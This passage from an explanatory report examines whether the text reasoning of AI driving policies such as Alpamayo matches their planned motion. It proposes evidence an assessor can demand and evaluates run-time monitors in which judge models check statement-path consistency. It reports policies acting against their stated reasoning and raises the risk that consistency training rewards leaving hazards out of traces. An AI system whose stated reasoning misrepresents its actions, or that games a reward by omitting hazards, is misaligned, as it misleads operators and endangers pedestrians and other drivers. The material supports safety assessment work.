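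Making the policy's actions depend more on its text should make the car safer around the pedestrians, where the text was usually right and the braking too weak. But the text was often wrong about the stationary car, so stronger dependence could commit the policy to following an obstacle that is not moving. Existing training has also left the dependence fairly weak. Both Alpamayo models still collided in most samples even when the researchers inserted an explicit instruction to stop immediately.

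A developer can also improve the braking directly. Theodoridis and colleagues retrained only the action-producing part of ReCogDrive, another driving policy, on scenes with added hazards and computed braking paths. Seeing the hazard raised the share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points before this training and by 41.4 points after it. Performance on ordinary driving barely dropped. The retraining makes the car safer whether or not its statements become more informative.

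### What an assessor should ask for

Manalu and colleagues caution that success on a single metric does not prove that reasoning is faithful. An assessor who wants to rely on statements such as "yielding" should ask for six kinds of evidence, starting with those available from ordinary driving logs.

1. Rates for safety statements alone. For each type of statement, the developer should report how often the policy generates it before the car does what it states and how often before the car does not, with the number of cases. Even if 59 independent braking statements in a row come true, this shows only with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% fail, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If braking statements make up 10% of traces, collecting them takes about 590 traces. Those should come from separate encounters, because consecutive plans in one encounter are nearly copies of each other.

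2. A scorer that training did not use. People are the best choice for at least a sample of the outputs. If a model does the scoring, it should be unrelated to the one that wrote the training labels or set the reward. The assessor should also see its error rate on safety statements, where overall accuracy can again mislead.

3. Edit tests on those statements. The developer should swap "yielding" and "keeping speed" in the traces, with nonsense text as a control. When Cercola and colleagues swapped Alpamayo 1.5's traces, its planned motion along the road changed less than it did after any other change they tried, including blanking the cameras. A statement can still predict the motion despite such a result, if the images produce both. But the link may then fail in unfamiliar scenes, where the images can affect the text and the motion differently.

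4. Hazard removal and insertion. Ordinary logs contain few cases in which a moving car must brake for a stationary obstacle, because human drivers usually avoid getting into them. In 273 moments from real drives with a stationary object ahead, mostly cars parked at the kerb, only 2.5% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans would have hit the object. When Cercola and colleagues put obstacles in the lane in simulation, 58.1% did. Matched scenes, with and without the hazard, show how much the text and the motion each respond to it. Theodoridis and colleagues built such pairs from real footage by adding the object to every camera view and changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow.

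5. Omission rates. The developer should report the share of inserted hazards that the trace does not mention, and the share of collisions and hard braking that no statement preceded. Comparing these rates before and after consistency training would show whether the policy has learned to earn its reward by leaving hazards out.

6. Closed-loop runs. A single plan cannot show whether the car would correct a mistake at the next step or repeat it. In 24 simulated scenes, Cercola and colleagues made the vehicle ahead stop where avoiding it required braking. Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with a run in which the vehicle drove on, but it still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 scenes. The text "slowing" would have matched the motion in a typical collision of this kind. The runs should also record how long before the movement each statement appears, because a warning that comes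 too late is useless to an operator.

### Checking statements while the car drives

Even a policy whose statements are usually informative will sometimes act against them. Yu and colleagues therefore propose comparing each statement with the planned path at run time. A judge model scores their consistency from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

The best version of the monitor also gives the judge the car's position relative to its lane, taken from a detailed map, so that the judge does not mistake following a bend for a sideways manoeuvre. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, this version found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matching outputs.

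People had separately labelled nine of these 100 paths as unsafe. The table shows how well each alarm identified them, with likelihood ratios calculated from the published counts. Jev 1.14 is a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text. The distance check ignores the trace and raises an alarm if another road user is in the area the car could reach in two seconds.

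| Source of the alarm | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging consistency | 7 | 19 | 3.7 |
| Monitor with lane position, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 3.9 |
| Monitor with lane position, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 1.9 |
| Two-second distance check | 4 | 33 | 1.2 |
| Reconstructed *Alpamayo-R1* rule | 2 | 20 | 1.0 |

When people found a mismatch between text and path, the chance that the path was unsafe rose from 9% to 27%. An alarm from the reconstructed rule left that chance at 9%. All these ratios are uncertain because there were only nine unsafe paths, but a mismatch does seem to be a useful warning. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, 10 contradicted their text, a proportion similar to that among the nine.

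Most alarms are still false. With Claude Opus 5.5, 18 of the 25 alarms concerned safe paths, so a car that braked hard at every alarm would usually do so needlessly. The researchers tried requiring two alarms in a row, with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, as the judge. This raised the share of alarms that identified real mismatches from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches detected from 88% to 60%.

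Speed is another obstacle, because the policy makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Qwen3.5-4B typically took 30.5 seconds to check one plan, and the larger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds. Jev 1.14 took about 0.1 seconds, almost fast enough to check every plan, but it flagged more than twice as many safe paths as Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers did not measure Claude Opus 5.5's response time. They suggest a monitor may not need to check every plan, since consecutive plans overlap. They tested only recorded outputs, so it is unknown whether acting on the alarms would prevent collisions.

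The monitor's task was also easier in the test than it would be on the road, because people had first removed the 50 traces that were false, unsafe or incoherent. Those traces accompanied eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set of 150. If a false trace reads "road clear, keeping speed" while the car heads for a cyclist at a steady speed, even a perfect consistency check raises no alarm, because the car is doing what the trace describes.
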